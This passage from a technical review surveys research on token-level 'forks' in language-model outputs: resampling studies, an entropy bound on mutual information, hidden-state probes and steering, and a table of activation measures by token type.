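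GPT-3.5 was tested on 30 examples from each of seven tasks. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change was 63% for joining the last letters of four names, 43% for MMLU, 27% to 32% for two mathematics tasks and a set of multi-step factual questions, 7% for short stories and zero for coin-flip puzzles. What counts as an abrupt change depends on what the researcher treats as the outcome. In the stories, the outcome was which of two given endings the model used, so a token could change much of the plot without being counted.

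Some forks were at obvious content words. In one factual answer, the outcome depended on whether the model wrote "Mia" or "Robin" as an actress's first name. Others were at punctuation or function words. In a mathematics answer, the outcome depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or "by", although the bracket only introduced a detail that the solution didn't need. Another fork was between "that" and "who".

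Unlikely alternatives also matter because a text offers many chances to draw one. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of being replaced by one that changes the outcome, the original outcome has a 37% chance of surviving. Bigelow and colleagues estimated this survival probability for real answers, counting only large changes in the outcome distribution. With two possible answers, a shift from 50% each to about 92% and 8% would barely count. The average probability of surviving to the end of the text ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 across the tasks.

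The outcome distributions also set a limit on how much a token choice can decide. Let H be Shannon entropy and p the model's next-token distribution. The mutual information between the token drawn and the outcome is

$$I_t=H(o_t)-\sum_w p_w\,H(o_{t,w})\ \le\ H(p)$$

It measures how much learning the token reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and it can't exceed the output entropy. Three invented cases show the difference between the two quantities:

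| Candidates | Effect on the outcome | Output entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hotel" 50%, "spaceship" 50% | Each always leads to its own story | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "big" 50%, "large" 50% | None | 0.69 | 0 |
| "of" 99.9%, "in" 0.1% | Any | 0.008 | At most 0.008 |

Contrary to the hypothesis, a token choice can therefore matter much on average only if the output distribution is fairly flat, though a flat distribution doesn't guarantee that the choice matters. The limit doesn't apply to the norm or the other measures, because they aren't computed from the output distribution.

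The main obstacle to using this criterion widely is the compute it requires, which was about a million generated tokens per answer. Sampling at line breaks instead of at every token takes less compute, but it only shows which two line breaks a change falls between.

### What hidden states reveal about forks

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues tested whether hidden states could replace some of this sampling. Using ten algebra problems, they trained linear probes to predict Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's outcome distribution from its hidden state at each token. At layer 8, the KL divergence between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

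The text also contains clues to Llama's later choices, which any competent model could represent. To control for this, Zur and colleagues trained a probe on the states that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct computed from the same text, and its divergence was 0.19. The error was smaller with Llama's own states, which suggests that they contain information about its later choices beyond what the text reveals. But the probes were tested on held-out positions, and neighbouring positions in one answer usually have similar outcome distributions, so both errors may be lower than they would be on new answers.

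They also tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer by adding a vector to its states. In one problem about profit and loss, steering often worked before the model wrote "loss" and almost never afterwards. The outcome distribution shifted abruptly at that token. Across positions, steering success correlated with the original probability of the chosen answer (0.57). They tested steering on only four problems, chosen because the model was uncertain about them.

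*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares several signals against resampled outcomes. For four models with up to 32 billion parameters, it divides solutions to AIME and graduate-level science problems at up to 128 line breaks and samples 16 continuations from each break. The proportion of correct answers at each break forms a value curve. Each method selects ten breaks, and its error is the difference between the value curve and straight lines drawn through those ten points.

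Output entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks without regard to content. In one solution, six of the ten breaks it selected came after the model was already certain to answer correctly. The paper attributes this to entropy's sensitivity to the choice of wording. Three other methods track changes in the answer that the model favours:

- One appends "So the final answer is" at each break and compares the next-token distributions.
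- Another uses the logit lens after the same added words to measure how strongly each layer favours the final answer.
- The last compares the state at the break with a direction learned from examples in which the model becomes more or less confident.

One of these methods had the lowest error for every combination of model and benchmark, though sometimes by a small margin. On the science questions, their average errors were 5.94 to 5.99, compared with 6.04 for GPT-5.5, which judged the importance of each step from the text alone. These results are for whole lines, so entropy could still locate forks among the tokens within a line.

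The successful methods either test for a particular answer or use a learned direction, and none simply measures how concentrated, long or changeable a state is. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) groups sentence-averaged states into clusters and finds that one cluster accounts for 14.0% of sentences where an agent commits to an action, compared with 5.9% of control sentences at matching positions. Several clusters were more common when the preferred action changed, for better or worse, so they seem to reflect revision in general. A sentence average can't show which token was decisive.

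### Measures by token type

In the table, "not reported" means that none of the studies discussed gives a figure for that token type, though other research may. Entropy and settling depth describe the state that predicts the token. Massive activations occur in the state computed after the model reads the token, and their effects on participation ratio and cosine change follow from the formulas.

| Measure | Determiners, prepositions and punctuation | Connectives | Nouns, verbs and adjectives | Later pieces of words or names |
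|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | Not reported | High for "however" and "since" in Qwen3-8B's reasoning | Not reported | Low for word endings in Qwen3-8B's reasoning |
| Settling depth | Early | Earliest for conjunctions in Qwen3-0.6B | Late | Earlier than the first piece in recalled facts |
| Norm | Extreme at delimiters and "of" in some models | Extreme at "and" in some models; often prominent in late layers | Not reported | Not reported |
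| Coordinate participation ratio | Very low where massive activations occur | Very low where massive activations occur | Not reported | Not reported |
| Window effective rank | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Feature count | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cosine change across positions | High if a massive activation appears | High if a massive activation appears | Not reported | Not reported |
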